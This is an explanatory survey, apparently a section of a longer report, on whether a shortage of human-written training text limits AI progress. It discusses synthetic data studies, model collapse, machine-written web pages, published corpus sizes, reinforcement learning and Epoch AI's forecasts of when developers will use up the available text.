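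Part of the improvement may also come from the choice of benchmarks. Tables raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points, but all the structured formats lowered scores on two tests of everyday situations. Niklaus and colleagues therefore warn against confusing better training text with text that merely resembles the test questions.

Variety in the generated text mattered more than how closely it followed the prompt. When asked for mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen 3 always included a problem and a solution, while the small open model SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution only 68 percent of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a sample of 10,000 documents, Qwen 3 started 7,619 with the same word, while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings.

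These results also mean that producing synthetic text can take much less computation. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens with SmolLM2 in about 14,700 hours of processor time. They estimate that the 400 billion tokens made with Llama for *Recycling the Web* took about 352,000 hours.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

The largest study of mixing proportions is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. To make the synthetic text, they used a 7-billion-parameter model to reword web pages, turn them into questions and answers, and write textbook chapters from outlines based on web text. They measured the trained models' loss on human writing from a wide range of sources.

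Training on reworded pages alone was no faster than training on web pages. In the larger training runs, a model trained on one-third reworded pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than one trained on web text alone. Textbooks alone gave a clearly higher loss than web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks began to give a lower loss than web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did not.

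A developer with a good corpus would gain less than this speed-up, because the comparison was with unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewording removes clutter, and a filter could provide some of the same benefit by discarding the worst pages. High proportions of synthetic text also harmed larger models more, so the results are weaker evidence about models of today's size.

Kang and colleagues put the best share of reworded text at about 30 percent. This figure is approximate because they tested 20 and 50 percent but nothing between. Niklaus and colleagues got their best benchmark scores with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text. The two studies used different web text and prompts, but some of the disagreement probably also comes from what they measured. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human writing, and training on plenty of human writing helps with that. Many benchmarks instead consist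 of questions and answers.

Both studies found that mixtures of human and synthetic text beat synthetic text alone, though for mathematics problems the difference was only 0.1 points. The human text did not have to be new, so the experiments show that developers need to keep human writing in the corpus, but not that they need a constant supply of fresh writing.

### A corpus grown from 58,698 articles

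The French company Pleias took the idea of a small trusted base further than the mixing studies did. Its corpus SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens that models generated mainly from selected passages of 58,698 Wikipedia articles, according to *It's All Training* (2026). Those passages contained about 80 million tokens, so the corpus is roughly a thousand times as large as its main source.

Pleias first trained two smaller models to imitate examples from a leading language model. One wrote questions about each passage, varying their difficulty, style and language. The other received the question, the passage and a related passage, and wrote reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the questions had false premises or were otherwise unanswerable, so that the final model would learn to correct the user or decline to answer.

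The company then trained three models with 600 million parameters and the same design and computing budget, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF files. It gave the last two extra training in answering questions, because they could not produce valid answers without it. The SYNTH model still led them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open questions. It came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on about 230 times as many tokens.

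In an outside comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained on SYNTH scored 10.0, while those trained on the filtered web pages of DCLM-Baseline scored 13.8. The models in this comparison had received much less training, and SYNTH's format may have suited the tests poorly. But Pleias did not compare SYNTH with a general corpus of filtered web pages, so its own results do not show which is better for training.

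The clearest limit is on factual knowledge. Pleias's largest model uses about 1 billion of its 13 billion parameters for each token. When asked about subjects in the original articles, it declined to answer 20 percent of the time, and 82 percent of the checkable claims in its answers were correct. On 600 Wikipedia subjects outside those articles, it declined 67 percent of the time, and accuracy fell to 62 percent. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined only 7 percent of the time on those 600 subjects and was 81 percent accurate. *It's All Training* describes the original articles as a hard ceiling on the model's knowledge.

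SYNTH therefore shows that a small collection can teach a small model to reason and answer questions if capable models write the training text. Those writing models had learned from far larger corpora, so SYNTH does not show that 58,698 articles alone are enough. When Pleias announced the corpus in *SYNTH* (2025), it wrote that fully synthetic training would not yet produce a model like GPT-5.

The method may be more useful for specialised subjects with little text. Pleias turned about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles into 460 million tokens of training text. Further training on this text raised the 600-million-parameter model's score on a telecommunications test from 41.6 to 56.7 percent.

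### Whether rewriting can add information

One objection to synthetic text comes from information theory. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state it using a theorem called the data processing inequality:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

X stands for what the model should learn about, D for the corpus and Z for the trained model. The mutual information I(X; D) measures how much the corpus reduces uncertainty about X. If the model learns only from the corpus, I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D), however the corpus is reworded, sorted or reread. For example, if no document gives the founding date of a small-town newspaper, a rewritten version can include the correct date only by a lucky guess.

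The inequality changes if something outside the corpus contributes:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

S is the outside source, and the added term is the information it provides about X beyond what the corpus already contains. S can be a writing model that has read about the newspaper elsewhere, or a program that checks answers, as in reinforcement learning. Li, Sun and Deng argue that repeated training on synthetic text can keep adding information only if such a source remains independent of the model in training. They trained a model to judge other models' answers, then repeatedly trained it on its own judgments. It became stricter each time and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed.

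Another reply is that the inequality limits the information a corpus contains, but a model with limited computing power extracts only part of that information. An encrypted book can contain the same information as the original for a reader with unlimited time, but other readers can use only the original. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measuring how much structure a learner can extract with limited computation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that changing how fixed data is represented can make more of its information accessible without breaking any law of information theory.

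Kim and colleagues' distillation experiments and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies support this second reply, because in both, additional text improved learning without adding new facts.

The two replies have different implications for a shortage of text. A developer of a small model can draw knowledge from a larger one, as Pleias did. The developer of the most capable model has no better model to draw on, so its gains must come from better presentation, checks, or sources that its earlier models did not use. Most published experiments train small models on the output of models trained on far more text, so they probably overstate how much rewriting can help the leading developers.

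### Model collapse

Training on synthetic text can also lose information. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models that each learn from text generated by the one before. They found that rare material disappears first and that after enough rounds the output bears little resemblance to the original text, an effect they call model collapse.

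The main cause is sampling. If a model produces a certain phrase with probability *q* per sentence, the chance that it never appears in *M* sentences is:

P(missing) = (1 − q)^M

A phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each generated sentence has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a million of them. In the simplest mathematical model, the next language model copies the observed frequencies exactly, so a missing phrase can never return. Common phrases take its place, and the next rarest phrases can then disappear in the same way. The loss grows if a model is too simple to represent the original text, like a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters, or if the training method introduces its own bias.

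Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that data set, and repeated the process for several generations. Later models predicted the original articles less well and sometimes produced text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. The researchers generated the text with a method that favours likely continuations, which may have made rare material disappear faster.

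When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly. Later work by Gerstgrasser and others, which Li, Sun and Deng cite, also supports this approach. Collapse is most severe when synthetic text replaces human text, and keeping the human text in each round's training set largely prevents it. Developers can do this because they still have their old corpora.

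Kang and colleagues found no sign of model collapse when they mixed reworded pages with web text, which counts against a prediction that even 1 percent synthetic text could be harmful. Their mixtures with textbook-style synthetic text did show some of the predicted damage, especially in short training runs. But they tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so models could still get gradually worse over several generations.

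Keeping old text protects what is already in the corpus, but it does not add the rare facts and new subjects that make more human text valuable. Synthetic text is least reliable for these, because a model seldom writes about things that rarely appeared in its training data.

### How much of the new web is machine-written

Developers also collect synthetic text without intending to, because people publish so much of it. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl. An AI detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10 percent of them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent.

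The 35 percent figure is the best available estimate for new pages, but it covers only pages that carry a date. According to Pew Research Center's published methodology for the study, such pages make up 10 to 15 percent of a crawl and are not a random sample. A separate study of newly published websites in the Internet Archive also found 35 percent, which makes a large error less likely.

Other counts differ because they cover different pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that AI has written about half of new English articles and lists since early 2025, excluding other kinds of pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 percent of all pages, old and new and in every language, contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, more than twice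 Pew's figure for all English pages. They corrected for detector errors and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, which may explain part of the difference. If Pew's detector missed many AI-written pages, the true AI-written share of new pages is above 35 percent.

If 35 percent of new pages are not human-written, a developer who wants only human-written pages must collect about 1.5 times as many new pages to get the same number. Removing the other pages is difficult. The two detectors that Pew compared agreed on 96 percent of pages, but most pages were clearly human-written, so the detectors disagreed much more often about the pages that one of them had flagged.

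AI-written pages may still be useful for training. The owner of a pizza restaurant may have a chatbot write the website but supply the menu and opening hours, which are new to any corpus. A page that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request probably repeats what models already know. Detectors cannot distinguish these cases because they measure style, not where the facts came from. The web's 35 percent is also not equivalent to the 30 percent of reworded text that worked well for Kang and colleagues, who chose the source pages and controlled how the model rewrote them.

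AI text is least common on well-known sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages from the sites most central to the web's network of links, such as major platforms and international institutions, and on 27.5 percent of pages from the least central. A developer could avoid much of the AI text by favouring central sites, but the less central ones include the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, which are often the only source of local facts.

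## Whether recent gains in capability came from more text

Developers can get more training text by repeating a corpus, rewriting it or loosening its filters. Models can also improve without more text if they are made larger or trained with a better method. If most recent gains came that way, a shortage of text would matter less than the scaling formulas imply. But developers usually change the text, the model and the method together, so it is hard to tell which change caused the gains.

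### Three ways to trace a gain

A researcher can hold the corpus fixed and vary something else, such as the number of parameters. Any improvement then cannot come from additional text, although a larger model may have learned more from the same text. Few developers run this experiment at full size, because it means paying to train several large models.

Comparing successive models from one developer takes no new training and covers models that people use. But it requires published token counts, and the models usually differ in many ways besides the amount of training text.

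Comparing a model before and after post-training isolates the effect of that stage, because both versions have the same pretraining corpus. However, post-training also uses data of its own.

Even a perfect experiment may not determine what share of a gain came from each input. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of a set of problems. More text alone would raise this to 25 percent, a new training method alone would raise it to 30, and both together would raise it to 50. The method seems to add 25 points if the developer adds the text first, but only 10 if the method comes first. Both figures are correct, so a statement such as "most of the gain came from the method" may depend only on the order of the comparison.

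### What published token counts show

Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published token counts for some of their publicly downloadable models. The table uses the developers' own figures. The MMLU scores are for models before their later training, while the Kimi scores are for finished models and come from a test of fixing real software bugs.

| Change of model | Tokens (trillions) | Parameters (billions) | Score (percent) |
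|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 (2023) | 1.4 → 2 | 65 → 70 | MMLU 63.4 → 68.9 |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3 (2024) | 2 → 15 | 70 → 70 | MMLU 68.9 → 79.5 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 (2024) | 7 → 18 | 72 → 72 | MMLU 84.2 → 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 (2025) | 18 → 36 | 72 → 235 | MMLU 86.1 → 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 to V3 (2024) | 8.1 → 14.8 | 236 → 671 | MMLU 78.4 → 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Flash (2026) | about 17 → 32 | 671 → 284 | MMLU 87.8 → 88.7 |
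| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to V4-Pro (2026) | 32 → 33 | 284 → 1,600 | MMLU 88.7 → 90.1 |
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 (2026) | 15.5 → about 30, including images | 1,000 → 1,000 | SWE-bench Verified 65.8 → 76.8 |

Such a table can't show how much of a gain came from more text when other factors changed too. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 1.8 times as much text as V2, but it also had 2.8 times as many parameters and improved training methods. These changes could have contributed to the 8.7-point gain in almost any proportion.

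Llama 3 is the best evidence that gains came from more text, because it had as many parameters as its predecessor but was trained on 7.5 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts that this increase would lower the loss by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats, depending on the constants, yet the MMLU score rose by more than 10 points. But Meta also changed the kind of text. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a quarter of Llama 3's corpus was mathematics and reasoning, and another 17 percent was code.

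The kind of text probably mattered for Qwen2.5 too. Alibaba concentrated on mathematics, code and breadth of knowledge when it enlarged the corpus. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 50.9 to 62.1 percent, while its MMLU score rose by 2 points, though MMLU also has less room for improvement at this level.

A model trained on more text can score lower than one trained on less. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion. Both counts include images. Scout scored 79.6 on MMLU and Maverick scored 85.5. But Maverick also has nearly four times as many parameters, and Meta trained it partly to imitate an even larger model.

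### Two models trained on nearly the same text

The two DeepSeek models from 2026 come closest to a full-sized experiment with a fixed corpus. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives their scores before later training, measured under the same settings.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token (billions) | 37 | 13 | 49 |
| MMLU | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
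| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

V4-Pro answered nearly twice as many of the factual questions as V4-Flash after training on only 3 percent more text. Most of the additional facts must already have been in the text both models processed, but V4-Flash, the smaller model, did not retain them. A corpus can therefore contain much more than a given model learns from it, which supports the view that existing text is enough. But V4-Pro took about four times as much computation to train, and its advantage would probably be smaller on a poorer corpus.

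The gain from V3.2 to V4-Flash is harder to explain. V4-Flash scored slightly higher with fewer than half the parameters, but it was trained on about twice as much text. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the gain to the model's design, data quality and training method together, though the extra text could also have made up for the smaller size.

Thinking time can hide such differences. After later training, V4-Flash did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it could reason longer before answering, but it still did worse on tests of knowledge. Comparing an older model that answers at once with a newer one that reasons for several minutes also measures the extra computation spent on each answer.

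### Why token counts are a poor unit

Developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a South Korean model whose tokenizer can combine several words into one token. The model's corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers the paper compares, so a table of token counts would understate the corpus's size by at least a sixth.

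The token counts also include text that no person wrote. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its training data. A rising count can therefore mean that a developer collected more human writing, generated more text or repeated text it already had.

Outsiders do not know how much text the leading models were trained on. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but it has published no such figure for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic and Google do not publish one for their current models either. Public lists of models also show no corpus size for Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, the large 2026 models from two companies that used to disclose it.

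Outside evaluators with special access cannot supply the missing information. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers. Claims about what drives the leading models' capabilities are therefore mostly inferences from open models, which may rely on a different mix of inputs.

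### How a model learns from checkable problems

Since 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model learns from its own attempts rather than from somebody else's text. One common procedure, group relative policy optimisation, works like this:

1. The developer supplies a problem and a way to check the answer, such as the correct number for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a computer program.
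2. The model makes a group of attempts, for example 16, each with its own reasoning. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training program compares every reward with the group's average: advantage = (reward − average) / standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
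5. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. It limits the size of each change, then moves on to more problems.

If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Problems are therefore useful only when the model solves them some of the time, so the developer needs harder ones as the model improves.

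DeepSeek published a clear test of this method in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, without first showing the model any worked solutions, to produce R1-Zero. The average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The pretraining corpus had not changed, so additional web text could not have caused the gain.

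Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. But researchers at Nvidia trained a model for longer and found some tasks that only the trained version could solve, however many attempts the original had.

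### Why a good later stage still depends on text

Training after pretraining uses relatively little text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the developers of SmolLM3 used 11.2 trillion tokens for pretraining and related stages, then 37.5 billion unique tokens for later training, or 0.3 percent as many. For Olmo 3, the figures were about 6.1 trillion and 45 billion, or 0.7 percent as many.

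The other 99 percent may still have been important. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model sometimes does, so a model that never produces a correct proof gets no reward for one. Pretraining determines what the model sometimes does.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built Composer 2 by continuing to pretrain Kimi K2.5 on a large corpus of mostly code and then applying reinforcement learning. To test whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile, Cursor's researchers gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it and then applied reinforcement learning to each version. The versions with more pretraining on code performed better after reinforcement learning.

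A forecaster who compared Composer 2 only before and after reinforcement learning would credit reinforcement learning with the whole improvement, including any part that the extra code made possible. The small Qwen experiment is good evidence that extra code and reinforcement learning work together in programming, but it does not show how much a larger general corpus would add to the results of reinforcement learning in other subjects.

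### Progress has outpaced the growth of corpora

Capability has recently grown much faster than published corpora. METR measures it partly by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of checkable tasks.

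The largest disclosed corpus grew by about a fifth over roughly the same period, from 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 to 48 trillion for a 2026 model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. More text is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the progress. This evidence is not conclusive, because the models with the longest time horizons come mainly from companies that do not disclose their corpora.

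The two growth rates are also in different units. Sinha and colleagues' formula shows that a small improvement in the reliability of each step can double the length of task a model completes. Completing tasks ten times as long therefore does not require ten times as much of any input, and a modest amount of well-chosen text could contribute a lot.

The trend looks more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from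 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models have done less well on work inside companies than METR's results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from those results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real projects are messier than test tasks, so a rapidly rising time horizon does not measure progress in all kinds of work.

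### Enough text, or a different shortage

One interpretation of these results is that existing text was already a sufficient base, and developers have since found better ways to build on it. The strongest evidence for this is R1-Zero and the difference between DeepSeek's two 2026 models. This evidence supports the no-bottleneck claim but does little to test the small-returns claim, because a model with a better base might have gained even more from the same reinforcement learning.

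Leandro von Werra, a researcher at Hugging Face, gives a different explanation in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*. He argues that models do well where good training data is plentiful and badly elsewhere, and that developers now lack data of a particular kind. He attributes models' success in programming to the amount and variety of public records rather than to the nature of the problems. Software developers merge about 500 million proposed changes into public projects each year, and the records include discussions, failed versions and corrections.

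Von Werra considers it an open question whether good models need reinforcement learning. He suggests it may be the most efficient way to unlock a new ability, which developers can then pass on by training other models on the first model's answers. Reinforcement learning would then be mainly a way to produce data. But he says imitation cannot easily teach a model to recognise the limits of its own knowledge, because no outside data set records what a particular model knows.

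DeepSeek's report on R1 gives this view some support. The company trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions. The first scored 47.0 percent on the AIME and the second scored 72.6 percent. Good demonstrations therefore helped this model more than its own trial and error did. But R1 had acquired its skill largely through reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show that developers could have obtained such solutions without it.

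Developers are willing to pay for specialised data. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had earned more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. These figures show that buyers expect the data to be valuable, but they do not measure how much capability it produces. Surge AI's revenue also includes payment for work that is more routine than writing expert problems.

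The two explanations overlap, because a collection of hard problems with reliable checks is a kind of data even if it contains few words. But they have different implications for what developers need next. Better methods should keep producing gains from existing text if that text is a sufficient base, whereas if von Werra is right, gains will slow in any field where nobody has recorded how the work is done or found a way to check the results.

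### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Similarly, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, subjects that developers had targeted and in which programs can easily check answers. It warned that other subjects may not have sped up as much.

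Kapoor and Narayanan also helped run one of the most detailed tests of open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results like conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

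The agents noticed many of the weaknesses because AI reviewers had pointed them out. They usually added caveats instead of changing the experiments, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. A second model repeated nearly all the same failures, but companies have released stronger models since.

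METR tested models on judgment as well as on checkable tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so there is progress on these tasks too, but it is slower or harder to measure.

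Books and journals contain a great deal of philosophy, but models trained on it are still worse than people at judging arguments. This gap weakens the claim that existing text and current methods are enough for every language task. Either the models need a better way to learn from those texts, or the texts lack something, such as a record of how an expert compares two arguments and changes their mind.

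Programming has both abundant records and easy checks, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Subjects with only one of these would be more informative. R1-Zero's progress without worked solutions suggests that checks can make up for missing demonstrations in mathematics, at least when the base model is already competent in the subject. For open-ended research, a developer could train one copy of a model on detailed records of real projects, including the failures, and another on an equal amount of finished papers. If the first copy became much better at abandoning failed approaches, missing data would be the more likely explanation.

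## Judging whether a shortage of text limits AI progress

Developers first pretrain their models on general text, even when they gain most from checkable problems or specialised records, so a forecaster needs to know how much general text is left. In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that developers would use up the world's public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. But developers can use up this text without slowing down much, and they can run short of one kind of text while they have plenty of another.

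### How Epoch AI built its forecast

Epoch AI began with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. To estimate how many pages Google lists, its researchers chose 100 words, measured what share of pages in a large sample of the web contained each one, and checked how many results Google reported for it. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index contains about 250 billion pages. The researchers' median estimate was also 250 billion, and their estimates ranged from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

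An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token = about 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the researchers estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They also estimated how much people write online each year. Adding up the yearly amounts gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach.

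They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Studies of filtering suggested that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough for training. Models can learn more from the remaining text by training on it repeatedly, so they counted it as worth up to five times its size. Epoch AI's summary puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and reuse worth a factor of three brings the total to 300 trillion. The 300 trillion figure already includes the benefit of repetition, so adding that benefit in a forecast would count it twice.

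To project demand, the researchers averaged two methods. One extends the trend in about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, whose corpora grew 2.4-fold a year, from a starting point of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other calculates how much text a compute-optimal model would need as computing budgets grow:

D = √(20 × C / 6)

C is the training computation in FLOP and D is the number of tokens. The formula combines the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter with the 6 FLOP that each parameter needs for each token.

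The researchers assumed that the stock grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, so demand soon catches up with it. The median estimate for when this happens is 2028, when the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and 400 trillion tokens. Overtraining brings the date forward because it uses more text for the same computing budget. Training on five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and training on a hundred times as many takes ten times as much.

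| Forecast | Estimated stock | When developers use it up |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | About 10 trillion tokens | Before 2026 (median 2024) |
| 2024, compute-optimal training | 300 trillion, including reuse | 2026 to 2032 (median 2028) |
| 2024, overtraining by a factor of 5 | The same | 2027 |
| 2024, overtraining by a factor of 100 | The same | 2025 |

### Why the date moved by four years

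The first row of the table comes from *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which classed a roughly even mix of selected web pages and edited sources, such as books and scientific papers, as high-quality. Epoch AI later multiplied the estimate of the stock by five because filtered web text had worked well, and by another two to five because repeated passes over the same text are useful.

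In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues were roughly right about the demand for text but underestimated how much was usable. They expected developers to use up the entire stock of 10 trillion tokens around 2024, the year Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Forecasters could underestimate the stock again, because it depends partly on filtering and training methods.

The supply of usable text can also shrink. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that within a single year, website owners had closed more than a quarter of the most actively maintained sources in the C4 corpus to AI crawlers. A developer that respects the owners' wishes may therefore be unable to use text that people can still read.

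Even a large error in the estimated stock of text changes the date it runs out by only a few years. Corpora growing 2.4-fold a year become ten times as large in 2.6 years, so the difference between a stock of 100 trillion tokens and one of 1,000 trillion moves the date by less than three years. The forecast depends more on whether corpora keep growing at that rate.

### The forecast in late 2026

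Disclosed corpora have so far grown a little more slowly than Epoch AI expected. Its trend rises from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 58 trillion in 2026, but the largest corpus a developer has disclosed, Xiaomi's, has 48 trillion. The largest disclosed size rose from 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens between April 2024 and April 2025, but has risen by only a fifth since then.

If corpora returned to the old rate, they would grow from 48 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in about two years, close to the median forecast. If they kept growing by 20% a year, reaching that size would take about ten years. No published corpus supports the scenario in which heavy overtraining used up the stock by 2025, but a company that keeps its token count secret may be much closer to the limit.

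Growth may have slowed because developers had trouble finding more text worth using, which would be a sign of a shortage. They may instead have found that money spent on later training improves their models more, which would be a sign that a shortage matters less. Token counts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading researchers have said publicly that developers have already used up the high-quality text. This seems to contradict a forecast that it will run out in 2028, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as high-quality. DCLM-Baseline's strict filters left 3.8 trillion tokens of English from Common Crawl. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web has about four times as much text as Common Crawl, so the same filters might leave about 15 trillion tokens there if the other pages are of similar quality.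 Several developers have used more than that. With looser filters, about 100 trillion unique tokens are available, and nobody is known to have used that many.

### Using up text and running short of it

A developer has used up the available text when its corpus includes everything that passes its filters. A shortage of text holds the developer back when more text would improve its models more than anything else it could buy for the same money. Either can happen without the other. A company can be held back by a lack of medical records before it has used up the available text, and a company that has used all of it can lack the computing power to learn more from it.

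*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests training methods separately for developers who are short of text, developers who are short of computing power, and developers who overtrain. A method that helps in one case may waste resources in another. Epoch AI's formula gives a rough idea of which case applies to the largest developers now. The largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues cite used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a compute-optimal run of that size needs:

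√(20 × 5 × 10^26 / 6) = 4.1 × 10^13, or 41 trillion tokens

Xiaomi's corpus would be enough. With fivefold overtraining, the same budget requires 91 trillion tokens, or about two passes over the corpus, and a second pass is worth almost as much as new text. A developer with only 15 trillion tokens of strictly filtered text could complete a compute-optimal run in about three passes. The total amount of text therefore does not seem to limit even the largest known training runs much, although particular kinds of text may be scarce.

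This could change quickly. Kim and colleagues cite yearly growth rates of fourfold for pretraining computation and 3 percent for web text. After five years at those rates, developers would have 1,024 times as much computation and want 32 times as much text, but the amount of web text would have grown by only 16 percent, and some of the new text would be machine-written.

At those rates, the number of tokens needed for a compute-optimal run would grow from 41 trillion to 300 trillion in about three years. If computation only doubled each year, this would take almost six years. A shortage of chips, electricity or money would therefore postpone a shortage of text.

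Better methods could also postpone a shortage of text. Developers would have to halve the text needed for a given result every year to offset fourfold annual growth in computation. Epoch AI cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year (range 1.3 to 6.3). But it does not know how much of this gain comes from using less text, so the estimate does not show whether methods are improving fast enough.

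### Larger models on the same text

When developers cannot get more text, they can still train larger models on the text they have, which Epoch AI calls undertraining. DeepSeek's V4-Pro retained much more than a smaller model trained on nearly the same corpus. To estimate how much larger models could improve performance without more text, Epoch AI used the Chinchilla formula with the refitted constants, held the text at 300 trillion tokens and let the number of parameters grow.

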